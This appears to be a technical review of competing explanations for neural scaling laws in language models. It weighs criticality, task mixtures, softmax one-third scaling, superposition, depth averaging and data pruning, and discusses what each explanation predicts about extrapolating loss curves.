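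*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a transition during training. Liu and Wang trained three-layer networks on MNIST and linked any two neurons whose activity was strongly correlated. The number of links rose sharply, peaked at around the 100th training step, and then declined. By then the loss had fallen from above 2.2, close to the value for random guessing among ten digits, to below 0.4. They interpret the peak as a continuous phase transition, similar to the one in percolation.

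The network passes through this transition in the first 100 of 200,000 steps, so the transition could explain the loss after training only if it had some lasting effect. It also fades in larger models, where many neurons stay correlated until the end of training. Scaling laws describe what happens as networks grow, so an effect that fades with size is a poor candidate for their cause. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar problem for recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. Only the smallest network had avalanche sizes that followed a power law, and the exponent depended heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Larger networks stayed subcritical throughout training.

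Liu and Wang also found power laws in the trained networks. For each digit, they cut the network down from tens of thousands of connections to a core of perhaps ten. The sizes of these cores followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, the same as for avalanches in many recordings of real neurons. But a core is a set of connections and has no duration, so the crackling-noise relation can't be tested. The sizes also come from networks trained with many different settings, and larger networks had larger cores. Pooling these sizes creates a mixture, which could produce a broad distribution without a critical point.

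One of their observations fits a mixture of tasks just as well. After the early transition, the losses on individual images developed a heavy tail, and further training mainly reduced the loss on a few exceptional images. A network that had learned the common patterns but not the rare ones would behave the same way.

### Avalanches from a shared input

Biologists have already asked whether avalanches can arise without criticality. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons. Five latent variables, which changed slowly and at random, made each neuron more or less likely to fire. They defined an avalanche as a run of time steps with at least one neuron firing in each.

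In one simulation, the size exponent was 1.89, the duration exponent was 2.11, and γ was 1.24, as the crackling-noise relation predicts. Earlier models with latent variables had produced approximate power laws without satisfying this relation, but the new model satisfied it over a wide range of settings. With a single latent variable, it did so only if the variable changed slowly enough. The relation also failed if the neurons were so active that all avalanches merged into one, or so quiet that every avalanche was tiny.

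The relation can hold without a critical point. The chance that an avalanche lasts longer than D falls as D^(-(τ_D − 1)), and the chance that it is larger than S falls as S^(-(τ_S − 1)). If longer avalanches are reliably larger, with S proportional to D^γ, these two chances must match, and equating the exponents gives the relation. A violation is therefore evidence that something is wrong with the power-law fits, but we can infer little about the mechanism when the relation holds.

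| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tanh networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Unbiased random walk | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Critical branching process | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unconnected neurons, five latent variables | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 |
| Many recordings of real neurons | about 1.5 to 3 | about 1.5 to 3 | about 1.1 to 1.3 |

In a critical branching process, each active neuron activates one other on average. Beggs and Plenz found the exponents this process predicts in cultured neurons in 2003, but many later recordings, including those from freely moving rats, have exponents closer to those of the latent-variable model. That model's power laws are only approximate, and a strict statistical test narrowly rejected them in one of the best simulations, which had tens of thousands of avalanches. The same test could easily accept a worse fit if there were fewer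 avalanches, so the evidence for power laws in real recordings may look stronger than it is.

Morrell and colleagues therefore undermine two supposed signatures of criticality: power laws in avalanche size and duration, and the relation between their exponents. Particular exponents can still be informative, because the model gave values of γ between 1.1 and 1.3 whenever the relation held and so doesn't explain the value of about 2 in ResNets. The rescaled shapes of avalanches also remain possible evidence, since the simulations didn't test them.

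This objection doesn't undermine the theory of initialization either, because the theory doesn't depend on avalanche statistics. Experimenters know every weight in an artificial network and can fix the strength of its input. They can calculate that signals die out on one side of the boundary and grow on the other, then test this by changing σ². Nobody can do this with a living brain, where an unobserved input could always be responsible for the measured activity.

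Latent variables can also explain a third signature, though less easily. To test for it, researchers merge neurons with similar activity into larger and larger groups and check whether quantities such as the variance change as a power of group size. In *Repertoire of scaling exponents across brain areas captured by a simple latent variable model*, Liu, Abdelaleem and Sederberg reproduced this scaling for most brain regions by changing the number of latent variables and how strongly they affected the neurons. The model needed some tuning, but the same tuning was necessary to match the very uneven firing rates of real neurons, so it is better justified than choosing the parameters to produce a power law.

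### Heavy tails in the weights

Trained networks also contain power laws that don't involve avalanches. The eigenvalues of a weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose measure how strongly the matrix stretches signals in different directions. For large matrices of independent random weights, these eigenvalues fall within a band with sharp edges. Training can give their distribution a heavy tail, and the tail's exponent is a good indicator of a model's quality. Martin and Mahoney named this pattern heavy-tailed mechanistic universality, by analogy with the shared exponents of critical systems.

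Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, review several explanations that involve critical points, including self-organized criticality, but find them hard to turn into rigorous statistical models. One related mechanism, a recursive process at the edge of stability, gives individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution. In real networks, however, the eigenvalues have heavy tails and the individual weights don't.

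In their own model, heavy tails have three sources: correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and structure in the network that restricts the directions its matrices can favour. They argue that the data cannot be the only source, because different architectures trained on the same data have different tail exponents. A parameter κ describes how strongly neighbouring eigenvalues repel one another. More structure means a smaller κ and a heavier tail. The tail is a power law for any finite κ, so the model does not require κ to take a critical value.

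Hodgkinson and colleagues also derive a scaling law without assuming a power law in the data. They consider linear regression on the network's learned features, with a penalty on large coefficients that shrinks as D^(-p) when the number of examples D grows. The loss then falls as

$$L \propto D^{-p\left(2+\frac{\kappa}{2g}-\frac{\kappa}{2}\right)}$$

where g is a second shape parameter between 0 and 1, and p is also between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is always at least 2, so Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 would require p to be no more than 0.14. The result doesn't explain why p should be so small, because p is a choice about the penalty. It shows that a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data, but it can't predict the exponent of a real language model without further assumptions.

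Hodgkinson and colleagues also cite findings that a network's spectrum before training can't predict its scaling law if the network learns its own features. This is probably the most direct evidence here against deriving the loss exponents from criticality at initialization.

### Renormalization

The renormalization group explains why very different physical systems have the same exponents at their critical points. To apply it, physicists average over the finest details of a system, rescale what is left, and repeat. Some features fade with each round and others grow. If the description stops changing, it has reached a fixed point, where the system looks the same on all scales and follows power laws.

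Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply this method to learning curves. They start with infinitely wide networks, whose learning is equivalent to regression with fixed features. As in the regression theories discussed earlier, the network learns its target one direction at a time. They assume that the eigenvalue of direction k falls as k^(-(1+a)) and that the target's squared component along it falls as k^(-(1+b)). With D examples and a noise level T, the network has learned the directions up to about

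$$k_D = \left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^{1/(1+a)}$$

The squared components that the network hasn't learned add up to an error proportional to k_D^(-b), or D^(-b/(1+a)). Random variation in the network's predictions adds a second error that falls as D^(-a/(1+a)), the same expression as in the quantization model. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the exponents are 0.25 and 0.17, so the second error falls more slowly and eventually dominates.

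Neither formula requires renormalization, which becomes useful when the network isn't infinitely wide or the loss function isn't a simple squared error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these complications by an extra term in the equations, whose effect on the loss curve fades as the data grow. Networks that differ only in this term therefore approach the same exponents, which is a form of universality. The exponents still depend on a and b, so they can differ between datasets. The theory explains why some details of the network don't affect the exponents, but it assumes the power laws that determine how fast the loss falls.

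The theory uses the language of critical points without requiring the network to be at one. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the directions that the network hasn't learned critical because the assumed power law in the eigenvalues leaves them with no typical scale. In similar equations for magnets, one term vanishes at the critical point in the simplest approximation. The corresponding term here is D/T, which grows with every example, so the learning curve describes a network moving away from such a point. The theory's equations also depend explicitly on the scale, so they lack the conventional fixed point that governs the transition in ordinary magnets.

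Shared exponents therefore don't have to come from tuning. Liu and Gore also place current language models in one universality class, but they attribute its exponents to generic features rather than to a critical point. One such feature is the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities.

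## Can the loss follow a power law when the data contain none?

Most of the explanations so far assume a power law in the data, whether in task frequencies, eigenvalues or correlations, and derive the power law in the loss from it. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this assumption is necessary by training transformers on sequences that contain no power law.

They started with an Erdős–Rényi graph, a network of points in which every pair has the same chance of being connected. Theirs had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 connections, so a node had about 13 neighbours on average. A walker repeatedly moves to a random neighbour of its current node, and the list of visited nodes serves as the text. All nodes are about equally common in this text, and correlations between them fall exponentially with distance. The text therefore lacks the power-law tail of tasks that the quantization model assumes.

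The reducible loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still fell roughly as a power law. The exponent averaged 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Results were similar on a graph that does contain power laws, in which a few nodes have very many connections, and the fit for parameters was even slightly worse. The size of the graph mattered more. With 1,000 nodes and 5,000 connections, the exponents were 0.67 for parameters and 0.68 for data.

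### From random walks to English

Barkeshli and colleagues then trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on a series of increasingly realistic languages. The simplest is a bigram language, in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from web text. The next two are text generated by a one-layer and a two-layer transformer, and the last is the web text itself.

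| Training text | Approximate entropy per token | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram language | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Nearly all of the fall in the parameter exponent comes at the first step in text complexity, although the team describes the fall as steady. The differences between the last three rows are no larger than the spread among the individual fits. The bigram language in the first row keeps the roughly Zipfian word frequencies of English, yet its parameter exponent is close to that of the random graph. Zipf's law for words therefore can't be what makes the parameter exponent of English so much smaller. Dependence on more than one previous token is a better candidate.

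The exponents also depend on the training recipe. Switching to a more conventional way of setting the initial weights and learning rates, and to longer contexts and larger batches, lowered the parameter exponent for web text from 0.50 to 0.35 and raised the data exponent from 0.41 to 0.51.

### What does simple counting achieve?

Ordinary statistics already predicts a power law in the amount of data for the random graph. Suppose we estimate each transition probability by counting how often the walker takes each step. The error in each estimate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. The loss is lowest at the true probabilities, so a small error raises it in proportion to the error squared. The excess loss therefore falls as 1/D, where D is the number of steps. For this graph, it is about 49,000/D once the walker has crossed every connection many times, or about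 0.005 after ten million steps.

Ten times the data would cut this excess loss tenfold for a simple table of counts (an exponent of 1), but only 5.6-fold for the transformers (an exponent of 0.75). Both exponents are far above those of large language models, which are around 0.3 once the fit includes an irreducible loss. The experiment shows that a power law in the loss doesn't always need one in the data, but it doesn't account for the small exponents that Hutter set out to explain.

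The result for parameters is more puzzling, since counting does not predict it. Barkeshli and colleagues note that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps, which suggests that gradient descent finds good solutions more easily in them. They also warn that using the best possible optimizer for each model size might remove the power law, because small models often fail to learn things they have room to store. Their random-graph results depended more on a careful search over training settings than their results for English did.

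### Exponents from geometry

An older theory derives small exponents from the shape of the data. The main papers presenting it are *Scaling laws from the data manifold dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) and *Explaining neural scaling laws* (Bahri and colleagues, 2024). A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. For example, photographs of a face as it turns from left to right lie along a one-dimensional curve, even though each photograph has thousands of pixels.

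Suppose D examples are spread evenly over a manifold with d dimensions. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many of them, so the distance falls as D^(-1/d). If the network learns a smooth function and joins up the examples with straight pieces, its error between them grows as the square of the distance. The squared error then grows as the fourth power of the distance, and so

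$$L \propto D^{-4/d}$$

A cruder learner that copies the nearest example's answer gets an exponent of 2/d. The argument for parameters is similar if each parameter helps fit a small patch of the manifold.

If the exponent is 4/d, Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 would require about 14 dimensions. The loss follows a power law for any d, even if no frequency in the data does, so nothing needs tuning. But the exponent still depends on the data, through d. It is also unclear whether the theory applies to text, because tokens are discrete and don't obviously lie on a manifold. Barkeshli and colleagues consider this explanation inapplicable to their sequences for that reason. The theory could still apply to the continuous vectors that a network computes from the tokens, though d would then partly be a property of the network.

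### Why softmax slows training down

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the small exponent to the softmax. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. To give one token a probability near 1, the model needs a large gap between that token's logit and all the others. Gradient descent widens this gap more and more slowly.

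The simplest case is a model that already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to become more confident. Let β be the overall size of its logits, and βg the gap between the best two tokens for a given input. If the top-ranked token is always the right one, the loss on that input is about log(1 + e^(-βg)). Once β is large, this is negligible unless the two tokens are nearly tied. Let ρ(g) be the probability density of g across inputs. The average loss is then

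$$L \approx \int_0^\infty \rho(g)\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta g}\right)dg \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2\rho(0)}{12\,\beta}$$

The slope of this curve is proportional to 1/β², and gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to the slope:

$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. Halving the loss takes eight times as much training. The details of the data affect ρ(0), and therefore the coefficient, but not the exponent.

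Liu and colleagues use a low-temperature expansion from physics, with 1/β as the temperature, to obtain the same exponent when the right answer is slightly uncertain. The law then holds only while the logits are large enough to make the softmax strongly non-linear but much smaller than those needed to match the target probabilities. When the target probabilities in their one-layer test model were nearly uniform, the loss fell more like an exponential.

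Language seems to be peaked enough. Liu and colleagues use Hoffmann's irreducible loss as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token, and estimate that the target logits have a standard deviation of at least 6.87. The low-temperature range starts at about 4.55, so the margin is small if the true value is close to 6.87. The estimate also treats the logits as independent, which they aren't in real language models.

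Trained models provide better evidence. The team evaluated the Pythia models at different points in training and fitted a power law plus a constant to each loss curve. The exponents were close to one third, and the curves for models of different sizes coincided once the constants were subtracted.

### Does the mixture still matter?

In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) derived the same law for a one-layer classifier without assuming that it already ranks the classes correctly, and they included the noise from training on small random batches. With a fixed learning rate, both the loss and the share of wrong answers fall as power laws with an exponent of one third. The noise matters only for the share of wrong answers, which would otherwise fall faster than any power law. Giving the inputs a power-law spectrum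 made the early part of the curve last longer, but the later part was still consistent with an exponent of one third.

Their most useful result for this debate comes from combining the classifier with a mixture. They imagined many sub-tasks, each with its own classifier, and let the frequency of the sub-task with rank k fall as k^(-ν). The total error then falls with an exponent of

$$\min\left\{\frac13,\; 1-\frac1\nu\right\}$$

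The second expression is the quantization model's data exponent, written with ν in place of 1 + a. The slower of the two processes determines the curve, so the softmax sets the exponent only if ν is above 1.5. If ν is 1.34, the value that Hoffmann's parameter exponent implies, the mixture sets the exponent, which is 0.25.

Kühn and colleagues describe one way the softmax could set the exponent even when ν is small. If a model has room for only the most common sub-tasks, its error approaches a floor, and the part above the floor falls with an exponent of one third. They suggest that this may apply to the Pythia models, since each had a fixed size and trained on a great deal of text. A mixture of tasks could then determine how much a larger model gains, while the softmax determines how fast a model of fixed size approaches its limit. They don't claim that the structure of the data is irrelevant,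 and their model assumes noiseless labels, which language doesn't provide.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Late in Pythia's training, the logits of the output layer stopped growing but the loss kept following the one-third law, which didn't fit the original explanation. The team had seen the same thing in its one-layer model when it added weight decay, which keeps weights small. The team suggested that the weights were rotating instead of growing, but couldn't derive the exponent for that case.

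*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) proposed a different answer. Transformers also use a softmax in their attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier token gets. The paper studied a small model with one softmax in the middle and another at the output. If either had to produce sharply peaked weights, the loss of the whole model fell with an exponent of one third. The proof covers many measures of loss, so the exponent isn't specific to cross-entropy, but it requires near ties, meaning that ρ(0) is not zero.

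In Pythia's largest model, the logits of some attention heads kept growing late in training, with exponents close to one third. The team then tested this more directly by training a model with 160 million parameters to match another model's logits under a squared-error loss. This training didn't use the output softmax, but the tail of the loss curve still had an exponent of about one third, and the logits in some attention heads kept growing. The output layer therefore can't be the only cause. An exponent also reveals little about the cause by itself, since one third was equally compatible with the earlier explanation (the output layer) and the new one (attention).

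### Width

Training time is one of the three resources in this theory. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines width, the number of components in the vectors that a network uses to represent tokens. A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent over fifty thousand tokens, and perhaps many more concepts. It can do so through superposition, in which the vectors for different tokens or concepts overlap slightly.

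The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m. At a width of m = 1,000, two random vectors typically overlap by about 0.03. Each active feature therefore interferes slightly with all the others. The loss depends on the square of this interference, so it falls as 1/m.

The paper tested this with a small network that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs it. When the settings discouraged superposition, the network kept only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in the quantization model. When the settings encouraged superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. But when frequencies were very uneven,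 falling with rank k as k^(-α) with α above 1.5, the width exponent was about 2(α − 1), so it depended on the data again.

In four families of language models with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m. A fit to the losses gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. But wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit doesn't show that width alone lowered the loss.

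### Depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for the number of layers, ℓ. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running result. If the layers all make noisy estimates of the same overall change, and the network in effect averages them, independent errors partly cancel, so the squared error and the loss both fall as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead take successive steps along a smooth path, like a computer simulating the flight of a ball, the theory predicts that the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

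Pythia looks more like the averaging case. In a model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers rotated the vectors for 99.6% of tokens by small, similar angles. In deeper models, each layer made a smaller change, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. Successive changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, which wouldn't happen if the vectors followed a smooth path.

However, in simulations by Liu and colleagues, networks learning a smooth path also had a depth exponent near 1 early in training, and the exponent reached 3 only when training had nearly converged. An exponent near 1 could therefore also mean incomplete training. The researchers discount this possibility because they want to explain fully trained models, but developers rarely train language models until the loss stops falling.

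In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the data affect the depth exponent. Their networks saw labelled examples and had to average the labels of the two most similar to a new input. With softmax attention, the reducible loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers for every data spectrum they tried. With linear attention, which has no softmax, layers beyond the second barely helped. On an easier task, copying the label of the most similar example, softmax attention needed only one layer, while the loss with linear attention followed a power law whose exponent depended on the data.

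The 1/ℓ law follows partly from this design, because each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples and the output is their average. But the experiment showed that the layers' errors differed enough for averaging to help, and that this didn't depend on the spectrum. Peng and colleagues also report signs of the same law in less simplified networks.

### Combining the three laws

Liu and Gore add the three contributions together:

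$$L = E + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}}$$

E is again the irreducible loss, and the other constants are coefficients. The amount of data D stands in for training time because each step normally uses new text. This substitution is only approximate, since learning rates and batch sizes change from run to run. The sum also does not follow from first principles, and Liu calls it semi-empirical in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*.

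A large transformer with width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when width is a fixed multiple of depth. Both then grow as N^(1/3), so the width and depth terms together fall as N^(-1/3). Training on D tokens takes compute C of about 6ND, and the best way to use more compute is to increase parameters and data by the same factor, as Hoffmann's team recommended. Each then grows as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6). Halving the reducible loss therefore takes eight times the parameters and eight times the data, or 64 times the compute. The exponents in Hoffmann's fit imply 0.15 instead of 1/6 (about 0.17), and those in Besiroglu's imply 0.18.

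Because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance in their main fits, the good agreement shows that these exponents are possible, not that the data favour them. The fits with free exponents are a better test:

| Runs | Width (predicted 1) | Depth (predicted 1) | Parameters (predicted 1/3) | Data or time (predicted 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Hoffmann's, about 200 runs | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
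| Hoffmann's, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

All the values are close to the predictions, which is impressive for such simple models. But the data exponent for Hoffmann's runs changes by four standard errors between the second row and the third, mainly because the fits include different runs. Farseer's parameter exponent is three standard errors below one third. Width and depth are hard to separate in Pythia, where Liu and Gore fitted three constants to six models, and impossible to separate in Farseer, where they always grow in proportion.

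The two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues fit the theory less well. Their depth is fixed, so parameters increase only through width. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the embedding table holds most of the parameters in all but the widest models, so the parameter count grows only a little faster than width. A 1/m law would then imply a parameter exponent of roughly 0.8, but the measured exponents for web text were 0.35 and 0.50. The data exponents of 0.41 and 0.51 are also above one third. These models may be too small or too briefly trained for a theory of large, well-trained ones. Still, Liu and Gore cite these experiments as evidence that power laws can arise without power laws in the data, and the results don't support their particular exponents.

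### Universality without a critical point

Liu and Gore call their proposal neural scaling universality because they expect changes to the data or the architecture to alter mostly the coefficients. The term comes from the physics of critical points, but the theory has no critical point that training must reach. Iron has its shared exponents only near one temperature, whereas in the softmax argument the one-third law holds across the wide range of values that β passes through during training.

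The exponents are shared for a simpler reason. In each derivation, one term dominates when the network is large or has trained for a long time, and most details of the data affect only that term's coefficient. The central limit theorem is universal in a similar way, since the average of many independent errors shrinks at the same rate almost regardless of their distribution. The depth law is a direct application of this theorem.

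The result still requires that the target probabilities be peaked, that features greatly outnumber dimensions, and that some inputs be close to ties. The random graph may not meet the last condition, because a node either is a neighbour or isn't. That could be one reason why its data exponent is 0.75 and not one third.

### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of text, and their measurements roughly agreed. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, the softmax is only weakly non-linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the loss follows the one-third law.

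Some evidence fits this proposal. Pythia's earliest checkpoints and the runs with the least data in Hoffmann's collection lie off the one-third curve. In the simulations by Kühn and colleagues, a power-law spectrum affected mainly the early part of training. But many theories allow for an irregular start, and Liu and Gore excluded the least-trained runs from their fits, so the fits can't show which law those runs follow. Also, the one-layer softmax model doesn't produce a data-dependent power law early on.

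The gap between exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 and one third may also come from the fitting, since only Liu and Gore seem to have subtracted the irreducible loss. If the frequencies of rare tasks fall slowly enough, the mixture can also set the exponent late in training, according to the formula of Kühn and colleagues. A fairer test would be to train the same models for much longer on TinyStories and WikiText, whose predicted exponents differ, and fit both curves with an irreducible loss. If Liu and Gore are right, both exponents should approach one third.

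## What does each explanation predict about extrapolating the curves?

Anyone who extends a loss curve to a larger model assumes that the power law will still hold at that size, with the same exponent. The rival explanations justify this assumption differently, and they make different predictions about which changes to the training recipe would make it false.

Near a critical point, a power law usually has the form

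$$y = A\,x^{-a}\,f(x/x^*), \qquad x^* \propto \delta^{-\theta}$$

Here δ is the distance from the critical point, and f stays close to 1 until x approaches the cut-off x*. All systems in a universality class share the exponents a and θ, so changing a system's details mainly changes A and δ. In high-dimensional percolation, for example, θ is 2.

If the loss curve worked like this, most changes of recipe would move its cut-off but leave its exponent the same. A new data set or architecture would usually change δ, and the power law would often end early because only one value of δ is critical. Researchers who could control δ could also check whether curves with different cut-offs coincide after rescaling, but they would first need to identify what δ is. One candidate, from Brill's percolation model, is the chance that neighbouring inputs follow the same rule, which nobody has measured in text.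 Hestness's team saw no sign of an early cut-off when they swapped one architecture for another. That is evidence against a critical point that requires tuning, though not against one that networks reach by themselves.

If a mixture of tasks explains the power law, the exponent depends on how often each task occurs, and the law holds only as far as the tail of rare tasks extends. Fixed-exponent theories, such as Liu and Gore's, imply that new data or a new architecture changes only the coefficients, as long as the network still has a softmax and predicting the text still requires peaked distributions.

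| | Critical point | Mixture of tasks | Fixed exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training text | same exponent, new cut-off | new exponent if the rare tasks have new frequencies | same exponent, new coefficient |
| Different architecture | same exponent, new cut-off | same exponent | same exponent, new coefficient |
| End of the power law | at a cut-off that depends on the distance from the critical point | once the network has learned the rarest tasks | once predictions are nearly as peaked as the text allows |
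| Best number of tokens per parameter | no prediction | rises with model size | constant |
| Reusing old text | no prediction | adds no new tasks | can keep lowering the loss if the text is varied enough |

The row about tokens per parameter follows from the exponents. In the quantization model, N parameters limit the number of learned tasks to a multiple of N, and D tokens limit it to a multiple of D^(1/(1+a)), where 1 + a is the task-frequency exponent. Neither parameters nor data are wasted if D grows as N^(1+a). With an exponent of 1.3, a thousand times the parameters need about 8,000 times the tokens, so the ratio rises eightfold. In Liu and Gore's theory, the best ratio is the cube of one coefficient divided by another, so it doesn't depend on model size.

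The exponents in Hoffmann's formula make the best D grow as N^1.21, although Hoffmann's advice to increase both resources equally seems to favour the constant ratio. Besiroglu's exponents, fitted to the same runs, make it grow as N^0.95. The gap between the two fits is about as large as the difference the test would have to detect.

The row about old text comes from Liu and Gore's argument that the number of steps, rather than the supply of text, limits training. In their account, the loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink as the softmax becomes confident, so further steps help even on familiar text. A learner like Hutter's learns nothing from a second reading because it stored every item on the first.

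### How far does the tail of tasks go?

Suppose task frequency is proportional to rank^(-1.3), and a network goes from 1,000 learned tasks to 100,000. If the list of tasks is endless, 100^(-0.3), or 25%, of the reducible loss remains. If the list stops at a million, the reducible loss after n tasks is proportional to n^(-0.3) − 1,000,000^(-0.3), and 14% remains.

A shorter list of tasks makes the loss fall faster, until the network has learned every task. Before that point, the reducible loss follows a power law minus a constant, which looks exactly like a power law with a lower floor. A fit that also estimates the irreducible loss will therefore get the exponent right but put the floor too low. Suppose there are a million tasks, the true irreducible loss is 1.70, and the reducible loss at 1,000 tasks is 0.50. The fit would put the floor at 1.63 and correctly predict a loss of 1.77 at 100,000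 tasks. For a network with room for ten million tasks, it would predict 1.66, but the real loss would have stopped falling at 1.70, when the network learned its last task.

The power law from a finite mixture can therefore end without warning, at least as parameters increase. An exponential cut-off of the kind found in percolation would give some warning, since the curve is already 10% below the power law at a tenth of x*. A forecaster could look for this deviation in a loss curve, though it is small.

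### What does it cost to halve the loss?

If the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(-b), halving it takes 2^(1/b) times the compute. That is 64 times for an exponent of 1/6 and about a million times for an exponent of 0.05. The 0.05 is Kaplan's compute exponent from 2020, which describes the total loss, so the two exponents don't estimate the same thing. Still, the compute required is very sensitive to a small number that researchers can measure only roughly.

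In the mixture account, compute grows as the product of parameters and data, or n^(2+a), while the reducible loss falls as n^(-a). The compute exponent is therefore a/(2+a).

| Task-frequency exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 2 million times |
| 1.2 | 0.091 | 2,000 times |
| 1.3 | 0.130 | 200 times |
| 1.4 | 0.167 | 64 times |

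The last row has the same compute exponent as the fixed-exponent theory, so even a perfectly measured curve of loss against compute wouldn't distinguish the two. Separate curves of loss against parameters and loss against data could, because the mixture would have exponents of 0.40 for parameters and 0.29 for data, while the fixed-exponent theory has one third for both. Changing the text would be a better test, because it should change the mixture's exponents but not the fixed-exponent theory's.

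If the exponents are fixed, lowering the coefficients is the only way for the current design to reach a given loss with less compute. A 10% cut in the overall coefficient has the same effect as using 1.9 times the compute, at any scale. Liu and Gore's formulas imply that halving the data coefficient is equivalent to using eight times the compute, compared with four times for the width coefficient and twice for the depth coefficient. The ratio of width to depth matters much less. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio is about 64 for Hoffmann's models, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

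### Changing the data on purpose

Data pruning, or discarding training examples that teach little, should distinguish between these theories. In the quantization model, most natural data are redundant because a network needs only τ examples of each task but sees far more of the common ones. If a curator could keep exactly τ examples of each task, D examples would teach D/τ tasks, and the data exponent would rise from a/(1+a) to a, where 1+a is the task-frequency exponent. With a task-frequency exponent of 1.3, the data exponent would rise from 0.23 to 0.30, and halving the reducible loss would take 10 times the data instead of 20. The raw pool would still have to grow as n^1.3 to contain enough examples of the rarest of n tasks, so the curator would keep a shrinking share of it. Under a fixed-exponent theory, pruning could lower the coefficient but not change the exponent.

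*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), the classic experiment, reported a stronger result than either. It analysed a simple network that learns to imitate another and showed that, with a good enough method of ranking examples, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. The learner is still unsure about each example that survives the pruning, so each one removes a sizeable part of the remaining uncertainty. As in the quantization model, the share discarded has to grow with the pool. When Sorscher and colleagues trained image classifiers on pruned versions of three data sets, including ImageNet, the error fell faster than a power law.

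This doesn't refute the mixture account, because the simple network had only one rule to learn. In a long list of unrelated tasks, each task needs its own examples, and no ranking can make the exponent larger than a. An exponential curve would rule out such a list, but over a short range it is hard to distinguish from a steeper power law.

Pruning has been harder to use well on large data sets. Sorscher's team compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet and found that most of those that worked well on small data sets did poorly there. The best methods needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) later studied models trained on captioned images and found that the best filter depended on how much compute was available. A small, carefully chosen set worked best in short training runs, but it lost its value as longer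 runs repeated it, and a less selective filter then did better. The mixture account would predict this, since a small set contains a limited number of tasks. It also suggests a limit to how much reusing text can help, though Liu and Gore already require the text to be varied.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined language-model training sets from 2019 to 2025 with model recipes from the same years. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

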